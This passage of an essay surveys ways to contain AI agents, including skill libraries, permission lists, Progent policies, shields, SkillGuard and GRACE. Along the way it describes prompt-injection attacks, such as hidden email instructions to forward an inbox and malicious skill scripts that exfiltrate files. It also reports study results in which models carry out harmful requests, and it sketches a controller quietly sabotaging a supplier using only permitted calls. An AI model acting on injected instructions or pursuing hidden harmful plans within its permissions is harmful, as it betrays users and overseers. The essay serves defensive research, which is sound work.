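3. Change one condition at a time, by several amounts, and keep everything else the same.
4. Run each module alone, both from clean starting states and from the states in which other modules stop.
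5. Run the whole agent and sort every run into four groups, according to whether it completed the task and whether it did harm.
6. Restart the failed and harmful runs with other modules, to separate bad choices from bad modules.
7. In simulation, repeat the runs with the preconditions switched off, to find out what they prevented.
8. Try pairs of changes together.

Changing one thing at a time lets the engineer trace a failure to its cause. If she moves the cup, dims the lights and puts a vase on the counter all at once, she won't know why the robot broke the vase. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) applies the same principle to skills written as text. It first lets the software select which skills to show the agent, then changes only the content of those skills, so a different selection can't explain the result.

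Testing changes in pairs is still useful because a policy may depend on two things varying together. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to place a nut on a peg, and the demonstrations always shifted both to the same side. In development tests, the policies failed when the two were on opposite sides, although each position was familiar by itself. A redesign that removed this dependence helped raise success in the shifted tests from 41.3% to 93.8%.

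As in admission tests, measuring only harm would favour a robot that does too little. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting a demonstrated skill to moving obstacles. In a cube-pushing task, one older method collided in 3% of runs but completed the task in only 5%. The paper's own method collided in 5% and succeeded in 89%.

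Step 7 tests the preconditions. Suppose the engineer puts a vase in 100 different places near the cup. With the preconditions off, the robot fails or does harm in 40 cases. With them on, it refuses 36 of those 40 calls, so the preconditions miss 10% of the cases they should block. If it also refuses 15 of the 60 calls that would have gone well, it loses a quarter of its good calls. The engineer can then tighten or loosen the preconditions and repeat the test with new vase positions.

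The plan can cover only changes that somebody thinks of, so a deployed agent also needs monitoring. *SoK* (2026), a review of skills for language-model agents, notes that current systems largely lack ways to detect such drift before it causes trouble. It suggests tracking each skill's performance and comparing it with the skill's history. The household robot's dispatcher could record how often each module succeeds, how long it takes and how often its preconditions block it. If open-the-door normally takes 15 seconds and starts taking 40, the dispatcher can suspend the module until an engineer has looked at the door.

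## Containing an agent by limiting its permitted actions

Besides testing and monitoring how modules behave, a designer can start from the effects she is willing to allow. She lists the actions or tool calls the agent may make, called a *limited action set*, and software outside the agent refuses everything else. The household robot's list might let it drive anywhere except the stairs and open any door except the front door. Its controller determines how it moves within those limits. The designer can enforce the list with a dispatcher or a mask, as with a skill library, but she chooses its entries for the effects they permit. This approach attempts containment directly, because the limits stay the same whatever the agent is trying to do.

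### A system that can only answer questions

The strictest limit allows an agent only to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call such a system an Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box*. They considered hypothetical systems far more intelligent than people and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

An oracle can only produce text, so it can't move money or unlock a door itself, but its answers can lead to anything its readers are willing and able to do. If someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, the oracle might tell her to mix two products that give off a poisonous gas. She would do the damage by following the answer, and the oracle would have stayed within its limit. An answer can also persuade a reader to do something she would otherwise have refused to do, or contain code that she then runs.

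Restricting the form of an oracle's answers helps, as it does with a module's arguments. If the system can only name one of four approved suppliers, the most harm it can do is to name the worst of them. If it answers in free text, the designer has to predict how readers will behave, including how carefully they will check an answer when busy. Using an oracle also means giving up every task that requires the system to act, such as fetching a cup.

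### One policy and three requests

Most agents have to act to be useful, so designers usually permit more than answers. Their usual guide is *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For an agent that handles refunds at an online shop, a policy might consist of four rules:

1. Forbid issue-refund if the order already has a refund.
2. Allow issue-refund if the amount is no more than the customer paid for the order.
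3. Allow read-order if the order belongs to the customer in the current conversation.
4. Block every other call.

The software goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that fits. Suppose a customer paid £40 for a lamp, and the agent makes three requests:

| Request | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| issue-refund, £30 for the lamp | No earlier refund, and £30 is less than £40 (rule 2) | Allowed |
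| issue-refund, another £10 for the lamp | The order now has a refund (rule 1) | Blocked |
| send-email, the customer list to an outside address | No rule allows send-email (rule 4) | Blocked |

The first decision depends on the tool, its arguments (the order and the amount) and the context (the price and any earlier refunds). The software has to take the context from the shop's records. If the agent supplied the price, it could get an excessive refund approved by claiming the lamp had cost £4,000.

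The second request may have been reasonable, because the customer may have found more damage after the first refund. The policy blocks it because its author didn't think of second refunds. The first request may have been a mistake, which the policy wouldn't catch because it doesn't check whether the lamp was broken. But whatever the agent does, the shop can't refund more than its customers paid.

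### Policies that change with the task

A fixed policy has to permit every action that any of the agent's tasks might need, which can be more than a given task requires. For example, the agent needs permission to send email if the user asks it to write to a colleague, but not if she only wants a summary of her unread messages. During the summary task, an attacker could use that permission to steal her email by hiding instructions in one of the messages that tell the agent to forward the whole inbox. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*.

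Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, therefore generate a separate policy for each task:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.
2. Ordinary software checks every call against these rules. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, a language model may propose a revised policy.
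4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If the new one permits no call that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

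Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires a summary of recent emails, posted to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The revised policy adds tools for reading emails and posting to Slack, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to her, which needs no approval. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the language model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver detects the extra permission and the approver can refuse it.

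Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a test with simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools without considering their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and left the agents completing fewer legitimate tasks.

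These figures show how well the language model wrote its policies. They do not test the guarantee, because the software approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval, so the reviewer's workload would have been light.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the policy prevents fewer attacks when the model already resists most of them.

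Progent's guarantee holds only between approvals, and its usefulness depends on the initial policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes the guarantees for depending heavily on correct and complete policies, since people make errors when they write policies by hand. Language models make errors too, and most of the failures on ASB involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues could stop all of these attacks with handwritten rules, but only by using additional human knowledge about which tools to trust.

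Some attacks use only permitted calls. For example, a seller might trick a shopping agent into preferring his product to equally permitted alternatives. Progent also doesn't check the text the agent writes, so a reader can still act on a harmful answer, as with an oracle. It doesn't yet cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, either. A rule can allow a £30 refund and block a £3,000 one, but a click at a given point might open a photo or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

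### Choosing an action without seeing its result

A stricter way to stop hidden instructions is to prevent the model from reading them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this the *action-selector pattern*. The model reads the user's request and picks one or more actions from a fixed list. Software carries out the actions but never returns the results to the model. A customer-service agent might have three actions: send the customer a link to her last order, direct her to the password settings, or direct her to the payment settings.

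Instructions in a web page, file or incoming email can't affect such an agent, however easily its model could be fooled, because the model never sees them. The model does see the user's request, so a malicious user can still influence which action it chooses, as can an innocent user who pastes in text from elsewhere. Either can at worst trigger an action on the list, so the designer has to make sure that every action is safe, whoever requests it and whatever values the model fills in.

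Limiting an agent's permitted actions can make it much less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant whose user asks it to move all her tax-related files into one folder. A language model is good at this because it can read a badly named file and recognise a tax return. Under the action-selector pattern, the model can't look at the files, so a programmer has to write a command that finds them some other way. They conclude that this mostly wastes the model's ability to search by meaning. In a customer-service version of the pattern, software compares each request with a list of approved ones and rejects any that differ too much, including harmless requests that nobody anticipated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base these conclusions on case studies and did not measure how many tasks an agent would no longer be able to do.

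An agent can also commit to its actions before it reads anything, then see the results as it carries them out. In this *plan-then-execute pattern*, the file assistant might commit to searching for files and moving them. A malicious file can't make it send an email, but it may be able to change what the assistant searches for and where it puts the files. Although each of these actions looks harmless on a list, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the assistant could use just these two to copy sensitive files to a public network drive.

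For tidying files, they prefer a third design. A controlling model sends each file to a separate model, which has no tools and can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the file concerns tax. At worst, a malicious file ends up in the wrong folder. This design keeps much of the agent's usefulness, but only for tasks that can be divided into small questions with short answers.

### Shields

Lists and policies mostly permit or block a call based on its immediate effects, but some actions are dangerous because they make later harm unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a *shield*, which permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whatever its environment does.

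Their simplest example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and each setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and". Another part of the formula covers the three-second rule. Software then computes the shield as follows:

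1. It combines the safety property with a simplified model of the tank into a game with 602 states. In each second, the environment chooses any flow that the model permits, and the agent sets the valve.
2. It marks every state in which the property is broken.
3. It marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, however the agent plays. It repeats this until there is nothing left to mark.
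4. The unmarked states form the winning region, W. In each state, the shield permits only those settings of the valve that keep the game inside W.

The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve could add 6 litres before the agent is allowed to close it again, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to the forbidden 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve could let 3 litres drain before the agent is allowed to reopen it.

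A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that in both cases the property holds during training and use, whatever the learning method. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

The proof applies only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If a new pump delivers 5 litres a second, the tank can overflow even though the shield has approved every action. The shield also enforces only the requirements in the formula. The tank's formula has no temperature limit, so the shield would let the agent supply scalding water.

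Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every environment, and mostly learned faster. In the driving simulation, the unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded one never did. The safety restriction therefore did not reduce these agents' performance, but the environments were simple and the models of them were accurate (exact, in the grid worlds).

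A designer rarely knows the environment that precisely. Suppose the household robot has crossed a wet floor 20 times without slipping. The best estimate of the risk is then zero, so a shield built on that estimate would treat wet floors as completely safe. But the true risk could be as high as 17%, by the same calculation that applies to a module that completes an exam without any failures.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields using the worst-case probabilities compatible with the data. The designer chooses the largest acceptable probability of a violation and the confidence level, which was 95% in the experiments. The guarantee is weaker than the water tank's because it permits some violations and has a small chance of being wrong, but it doesn't require knowing the true probabilities.

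In simulated environments, including versions of Pacman, ordinary shields built on single best estimates frequently broke the safety limit when they had small or moderate amounts of data, although their agents often scored well. The cautious shields kept to the limit, but their agents scored lower until more data became available. In one version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that the software could not construct a cautious shield.

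The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Collecting that many is easy in a simulator but impractical with a physical robot, for example on a wet floor. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of the work in simulations by generating the model automatically from a grid world's software and computing the shield once, before training. No such software exists for a real kitchen, so the robot's designer would still have to build a model and check it.

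### The case for a boundary outside the agent

In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on AI agent safety, makes a general argument for controls of this kind. The "box" is a layer of control outside the agent that limits which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. The box must be deterministic, so that it always treats the same call under the same conditions the same way.

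He starts by arguing that people use agents because they find ways around problems nobody planned for. Careful training and prompting make an agent more likely to behave well, but any attempt to guarantee safety by constraining its reasoning has to restrict the flexibility that makes it useful. It is also very hard to prove anything about what a language model will think. But an agent changes the world only through its tools, so a designer who controls them can leave its reasoning alone and still know exactly what it can't do. If the tools allow only one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the designer can work out the largest possible loss without knowing anything about the latest prompt injection.

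In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment and can send network traffic only to a gateway, which checks every call against a policy. He describes Amazon's own products for doing this, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the argument doesn't depend on those products, and Progent's results support part of it, since rules outside the model stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded against the model alone.

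A boundary is only as good as its specification, as Brooker's own example shows. He describes a rule that limits refunds to the purchase price and to one per order, but his sample policy checks only who is calling the refund tool and whether the amount is below 500. He includes the sample to show what a policy looks like, not as a finished product. But if a shop copied it, the agent could refund £499 for a £40 lamp, and do so a hundred times, even with the gateway enforcing the policy perfectly.

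A policy can block only the calls that are checked against it. Progent can be installed without changing the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues note that this method can't protect the agent's built-in tools, because calls to those tools bypass the software that checks the policy.

The reply is correct, but it is a reason to test boundaries rather than to rely on the agent's good behaviour. An engineer can read a policy, run requests through it and work out the most damaging sequence of calls it permits. She cannot reliably do any of this with the inside of a language model. With Brooker's sample policy, she would notice within a minute that nothing limits the number of refunds.

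## Comparing skill modules with limited action sets as containment

A permission list limits an agent's effects directly, but a skill library does so only if several other things are true. The argument that skill-only control contains an agent has four premises:

1. Every effect comes from a module call.
2. Each module is safe wherever the agent can call it.
3. Safe modules stay safe in sequence.
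4. The agent can't change the library.

If all four are true, the agent is safe whatever its controller is trying to do. The argument for a permission list is much the same, with permitted tool calls in place of modules, so most objections apply to both designs, though not equally.

### Every effect comes from a module call

Skill modules contain an agent only if it has no other way to act. A password left within its reach or an open command line lets it bypass them. Permission lists have the same weakness. An agent that chats with its owner in free text also affects the world without calling a module, unless the designer treats each reply as a module call and restricts its content.

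The designs differ in how often the software checks the agent. A dispatcher checks a module call once, and the module may then issue hundreds of primitive actions. Software that enforces a permission list can check each one. Suppose a module for paying invoices also sends a copy of each invoice to an analytics company, because its programmer reused some code without reading it. The dispatcher would approve the call, but a rule that limits network traffic to the bank's address would block the copy.

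### Each module is safe wherever the agent can call it

This premise is the hardest one to establish for a skill library. A module may run for minutes and react to whatever it encounters, so an engineer needs thousands of clean runs to show that it is rarely unsafe, and the result may not hold once conditions change. The premise also has to hold for every value the controller can give a module, since a module that microwaves an object is safe with soup but not with a phone.

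A permission list works only if every permitted call is acceptable whenever the rules allow it. This is usually easier to judge, because the reviewer considers the largest effect of a single call rather than a long stretch of behaviour. For example, the worst case for a payment of at most £480 to an approved supplier stays the same even if the bank redesigns its website. But nobody can assess a permission as broad as clicking anywhere on a screen or running any command.

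### Safe modules stay safe in sequence

Suppose an office agent is allowed to read the payroll file and email suppliers. At the end of the month, it reads the file to check that the salaries add up to the amount leaving the bank. The names and salaries of 40 employees are now in the text its language model works from. A supplier then asks why a payment is late. The agent replies that the payroll run caused the delay, and pastes in the file as evidence.

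Each step was acceptable by itself, since reading the file disclosed nothing outside the company and the supplier was an approved contact. A dispatcher checking module calls would have allowed both steps, as would a permission list checking tool calls. The leak didn't require bad intentions from the agent, although an attacker could cause the same leak by hiding a request for staff details in an invoice.

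In principle, testing each module thoroughly enough would rule this out. As with a shield, the tests would have to show that any module called in a safe situation keeps the agent in a safe situation until the module ends. But the description of a safe situation has to cover everything that affects safety, including what the agent has read. An engineer who tested the email module only on agents that had read invoices could miss that it leaks salaries when the agent has read salary data.

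There are several ways to prevent the leak, and they work under either design:

- *Limit what the agent reads.* Software adds up the salaries and tells the agent only whether the total matches. The agent can still do its job, but it never has a salary to leak.
- *Limit what it sends.* The agent fills in a template instead of writing free text. If it can type any number into the "amount paid" field, it can still enter somebody's salary, so the software should copy that number from the invoice.
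- *Limit the order.* The software blocks email once the agent has read the payroll file. This is safe but inconvenient, because the agent can't answer suppliers until it starts a new session without the file.

Somebody first has to notice that the two calls are dangerous together. Five modules make 20 ordered pairs of different modules, which a reviewer can go through in an hour or two. A library of 78 makes 6,006 pairs, before counting longer sequences. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, give a rough formula for the total risk from N possible sequences:

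R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Here r is the average chance that the agent follows a given sequence and causes harm. If r is 0.1%, the total risk is about 2% for 20 pairs and over 99% for 6,006. The formula treats the sequences as alike and independent, which real ones are not, so it mainly shows how quickly small risks add up.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether language-model agents combine harmless skills in harmful ways. Each of their 150 cases paired a skill that could only find things, such as files or devices, with one that could act on them. The agents worked in a simulated environment, and a run counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the same target it had found. With one skill alone, the average harmful rate was at most 1.4%. It was 33.6% when agents had both skills and an ordinary request that didn't tell them to chain the skills harmfully.

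Much of that contrast follows from the definition, because an agent with only one of the skills can hardly both find a target and act on it. The differences between models are more informative. With the ordinary request, DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful sequence in 91.5% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. The skills permitted the sequence for every model, so Opus's result reflects its behavior rather than a limit on what it could do.

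One skill's output can also change how the controller uses another. In a second experiment, agents asked to install something harmful did so in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% when a security-review skill had first endorsed it. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it every time it was endorsed and never otherwise. An office agent might similarly treat a skill's report that "this invoice looks normal" as permission to pay.

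Combinations like the payroll one are common among published skills. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 651 skills from a public registry, all of which had individually passed a check for dangerous combinations of abilities. The same check flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs, most often because one skill could read files and the other could send data over a network.

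Most of these warnings were false alarms. A human reviewer judged 200 of them, and after adjusting for how common each type was, about 18% were real risks. For the file-and-network combination, two out of 20 were real. Blocking every flagged pair would therefore exclude many harmless ones, but 18% of all the warnings is still thousands of real risks that checking skills one at a time would miss.

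### The agent can't change the library

An agent that can edit its skill modules or its permission list can remove the limits they impose. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes permission files among the things an agent needs permission to modify.

This premise fits skill libraries less well because many are meant to grow. SpeedRunner, for example, rewrites its functions after every ten tasks, and much of its performance comes from those changes. Permission lists sometimes change too, but a solver can check whether a new list permits anything the old one blocked, as in Progent. No general method can do the same for two arbitrary programs, and comparing two neural networks is no easier. A person therefore has to retest a changed module, while software can approve a stricter permission list immediately.

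### One agent under both designs

Suppose a company builds two versions of its office agent. One can call only five skill modules, which the company extracted from recordings of a clerk at work. The other can call only five tools, each with a limit that a manager set.

| Job | Skill module | Permitted tool and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | open-invoice finds the newest invoice and copies out the details | read-file works only in the invoice folder |
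| Check salaries | check-payroll opens the file and compares the total with the bank transfer | read-payroll opens that one file and can't change it |
| Pay | pay-invoice fills in the form on the bank's website and submits it | send-payment pays approved suppliers, once per invoice, up to the amount due |
| Write to suppliers | email-supplier writes and sends a message | send-email works only with approved addresses |
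| Keep records | update-ledger adds a row to the spreadsheet | add-row can't delete or alter earlier rows |

The two versions do the same work, but their restrictions differ:

| Question | Five modules | Five permitted tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | The clerk's habits and the method that extracted the modules | The manager |
| What does it bound? | Behaviour, meaning how the agent carries out a job | Authority, meaning what the agent may change |
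| What must a reviewer read? | The code of every module, or test results if the module is a network | The five limits, and what each tool does |
| What happens on a new task? | The agent lacks a module or misuses a similar one | The agent can improvise within its limits, well or badly |
| What happens when conditions change? | A module may carry on and do the wrong thing | The limits still apply as long as the tools work as before |

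A learned library reflects what was useful in the data, while a permission list reflects what someone judged acceptable. If the clerk always paid invoices without checking that the goods had arrived, the pay-invoice module will do the same. The manager can make mistakes too, for example by giving the agent access to a whole drive because listing the right folders takes too long. But the manager at least has to consider what the agent should be allowed to do, whereas a module can be extracted without anyone considering it.

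The reviewer's work differs most between the two agents when she wants to know the worst possible loss. If unpaid invoices total £20,000, she can work out from the limits on send-payment that the agent with permitted tools can pay out at most £20,000, all of it to approved suppliers. For the agent with skill modules, she would have to check every step pay-invoice takes on the bank's website and consider what happens if a page fails to load.

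Now suppose a supplier grants a £60 discount on a £480 invoice. The clerk always paid in full, so the pay-invoice skill cannot pay £420. The agent restricted to skills can only report the problem or pay too much. The agent with permitted tools can send £420, because its limit is £480, but that limit would also let it send £42 by mistake.

A change to the bank's website has the opposite effect. Suppose the bank switches the positions of the amount and payment reference boxes, and this invoice's reference is 48213. If pay-invoice fills in the boxes by position, it will try to pay £48,213. The send-payment tool would reject that amount whatever caused the mistake. The robot skills that Xu and colleagues tested failed in a similar way when they completed tasks by knocking over obstacles that hadn't been there during learning.

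A permission list can also fail when conditions change. If the payment company starts reading amounts in pounds instead of pence, a payment of 48,000 changes from £480 to £48,000. The rule still compares 48,000 with the 48,000 pence due, so it approves the payment. Someone therefore has to test the tools after every update, although five simple tools take less testing than five long modules.

Modules can also be stricter than tools. A check-payroll module could return only "match" or "no match", whereas the read-payroll tool gives the agent every salary. The company could offer this check as a tool instead, but it would then be putting a small module on its permission list. A module helps to contain an agent when someone has designed it to limit what the agent learns or changes, and extracting modules from successful work doesn't by itself create those limits.

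### Benign skills and harmful requests

Giving an agent useful skills can make it more likely to act on a harmful request. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with and without written skills. It used 316 pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful in each pair, from three tests covering household tasks, online tools and general computer use. In the runs with skills, software found the three skills most relevant to each request and added their text to the model's instructions. The tools, permissions and starting conditions stayed the same.

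On average, the skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action, from 43.1% to 53.4%. In one example, the agent refused to microwave a phone when it had no skills, but when given a skill that described how to use the microwave, it recognised the danger and microwaved the phone anyway.

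The relevance of the skills seems to matter more than the extra text. When Zhang and colleagues chose skills at random, the unsafe rate was 43.4%, almost the same as with no skills. With unrelated text of the same length, it was 39.1%. For the model Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step instructions from relevant skills also lowered the unsafe rate on all three tests.

These skills guide the agent but don't confine it, since it keeps every tool it had before. The study therefore doesn't show that skill-only control makes agents less safe. It does show that a harmless procedure can serve a harmful purpose, which is a problem for restricted agents too. If a skill-only robot has a module for microwaving any object, its controller can still use that module to microwave the phone.

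After 100 rounds of editing the skills based only on harmless tasks, success on those tasks rose by another 9.6 percentage points, but the unsafe rate also rose by 4.9. The editing process never used harmful requests, so nothing in it screened out changes that made them easier to carry out. Engineers who let a skill library improve itself should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if all the feedback comes from legitimate work.

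Zhang and colleagues also tried a guard, a language model that approved or blocked each tool call before it ran. The guard received the request, the recent steps and the proposed call, but not the text of the skills. For Qwen3-30B, the unsafe rates were:

| Test | No skills | Skills | No skills, with guard | Skills, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 71.3% | 86.7% | 38.7% | 44.0% |
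| Online tools | 22.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Computer use | 53.8% | 66.2% | 16.9% | 20.0% |

The guard reduced the unsafe rate by much more than the skills had raised it. It also lowered the success of the agent with skills on harmless tasks by an average of 5.8 percentage points, but that agent still did better than one with neither skills nor a guard. This is good evidence for checking individual calls but weaker evidence for permission lists, because the guard judged each call in context, not against a fixed list. The guard also let through unsafe actions in 44% of the harmful household requests, which is far too many for a home robot.

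### SkillGuard, which ties permissions to skills

A designer can combine the two approaches by giving each skill its own permissions. In Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard, every skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists what the skill may do, such as reading files or sending data to the web. The system works as follows:

1. When the agent loads a skill, the software adds the permissions in its manifest to those for the current session.
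2. Before each tool call, the software works out which permission the call requires.
3. It allows the call, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the session's permissions.
4. If the call runs a command or script, another language model first reads the code to find out what else it would do.

For example, a skill for editing Word documents needs to read and write files. An attacker adds a step that runs a "backup" script that sends the document to the attacker's server. The manifest doesn't include sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

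Pan and colleagues tested this on 50 skills with three commercial agents. They wrote the manifests from the safe version of each skill, then gave the agents versions containing malicious instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. The software approved every request that a manifest covered, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks.

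The agents completed 80.6% of their legitimate tasks, down from 87.1%. The whole drop came from one agent, Codex CLI, which went from completing 40 of 41 tasks to 32. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests may have left out permissions that the tasks needed, a common problem with permission lists.

Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill already had. One malicious skill contained an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". SkillGuard did not block it because the skill was allowed to send email. A list of approved addresses would have stopped this attack but not the payroll leak, because the supplier was already an approved contact.

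SkillGuard would probably allow the payroll leak too. It checks each call against the permissions for the whole session, and every loaded skill can add to them. If one skill may read files and another may send email, the session permits both. To prevent the leak, the software would also need a rule about where the contents of the payroll file may go.

### GRACE, which permits types of behaviour

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* describes a system that sets limits at the level of whole behaviours but checks individual actions. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, separate the agent into three parts:

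1. A moral module applies explicit rules to the situation and produces a list of permitted macro-action types, such as "report a risk of harm". Each type describes a kind of behaviour and may cover many different sequences of actions.
2. A decision-making module, which can be any existing agent, chooses a primitive action that serves its goal and fits a permitted type.
3. A guard checks whether the action really fits, and blocks it if not.

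Their example is an AI therapist. A patient tells it that he is going to a park to hurt himself. Its rules require it to protect private information, including his location, so at first it can't report the danger. A human adviser then adds a rule that it must report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy. If the agent proposes to phone someone, the guard can check whether the number belongs to an emergency service.

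GRACE leaves the agent to choose every primitive action itself, whereas a skill library supplies ready-made routines. Like a permission list, GRACE relies on people to decide what is acceptable. But "report a risk of harm" is closer to how people think about right and wrong than a list of permitted phone numbers and tools.

The hard part is deciding which type an action belongs to. An office agent that opens the payroll file may be starting to check the total or starting to leak the file, and the action is the same in both cases. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's check may be exact in some settings but only probabilistic in others. They report two proof-of-concept implementations but leave to later work how reliable the system is and how much it reduces performance.

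### The alignment case for modular systems

Some AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, prefer modular systems for broader reasons. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each performing particular tasks under human guidance, rather than a single agent with its own goals. It also proposes constraining what systems can do by restricting the information and resources that reach them.

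Under related proposals, engineers would assemble specialised modules for a task and separate them afterwards. They could test each module on its own, replace a faulty one without retraining the whole system, and insert checks between modules. If no module ran for long or had access to the whole project, it would be harder for any module to carry out a long-term plan of its own.

These arguments apply only partly to an agent with a skill library. A typical skill-only agent has one controller that receives the results of every module and chooses every call, so it can send the contents of the payroll file through the email module. In a system that followed Drexler's proposal more closely, the service that wrote to suppliers would never receive payroll data, so it couldn't leak them. This protection comes from separating information, which dividing the agent's behaviour into modules doesn't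 do by itself.

Drexler says that the services model reduces the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need further study. His services can include one that develops new services. This would be a problem for a restricted agent, because if the agent could call that service, it could extend its own skill library.

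The main objection is that a capable controller can carry out a harmful plan using only harmless parts. Suppose the office agent's controller is trying to drive a supplier out of business. It politely questions each of that supplier's invoices and pays them on the last possible day, while paying a competitor at once. A careful clerk might do any one of these things. The harm comes from which modules the controller calls and when, so testing the modules wouldn't reveal it. A permission list wouldn't prevent it either, unless someone had thought to limit payment delays.

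This objection is convincing, but limits are still useful. A limit on a total, such as the £20,000 in unpaid invoices, holds whatever the agent plans. Limits also work for other things that software can count, such as deleted files or emails sent per day. They don't work for secrets, because a single email can reveal all 40 salaries.

### The missing comparison

A limited search of papers since October 2025 found no experiment that tested the same agent once with a skill library and once with a permission list. The closest work addresses different questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the controllability of AI agents, compared an agent without added controls with two versions that used skills to make it safer. The skills reduced some unsafe behaviour but did not control the agent reliably. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether agents choose skills and tools with more power than a task needs. It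 ranks the skills and tools on a scale from 0 to 4 that could be useful in a direct comparison.

Such a comparison would need four versions of one agent, one with a skill library, one with a permission list, one with both and one with neither. All four would attempt the same tasks, including new ones and familiar ones under changed conditions, and the experimenter would record success and harm separately. She would also need to repeat the tests with a controller told to cause as much harm as possible, because even the unrestricted version might look safe if the controllers tested rarely attempt anything harmful.
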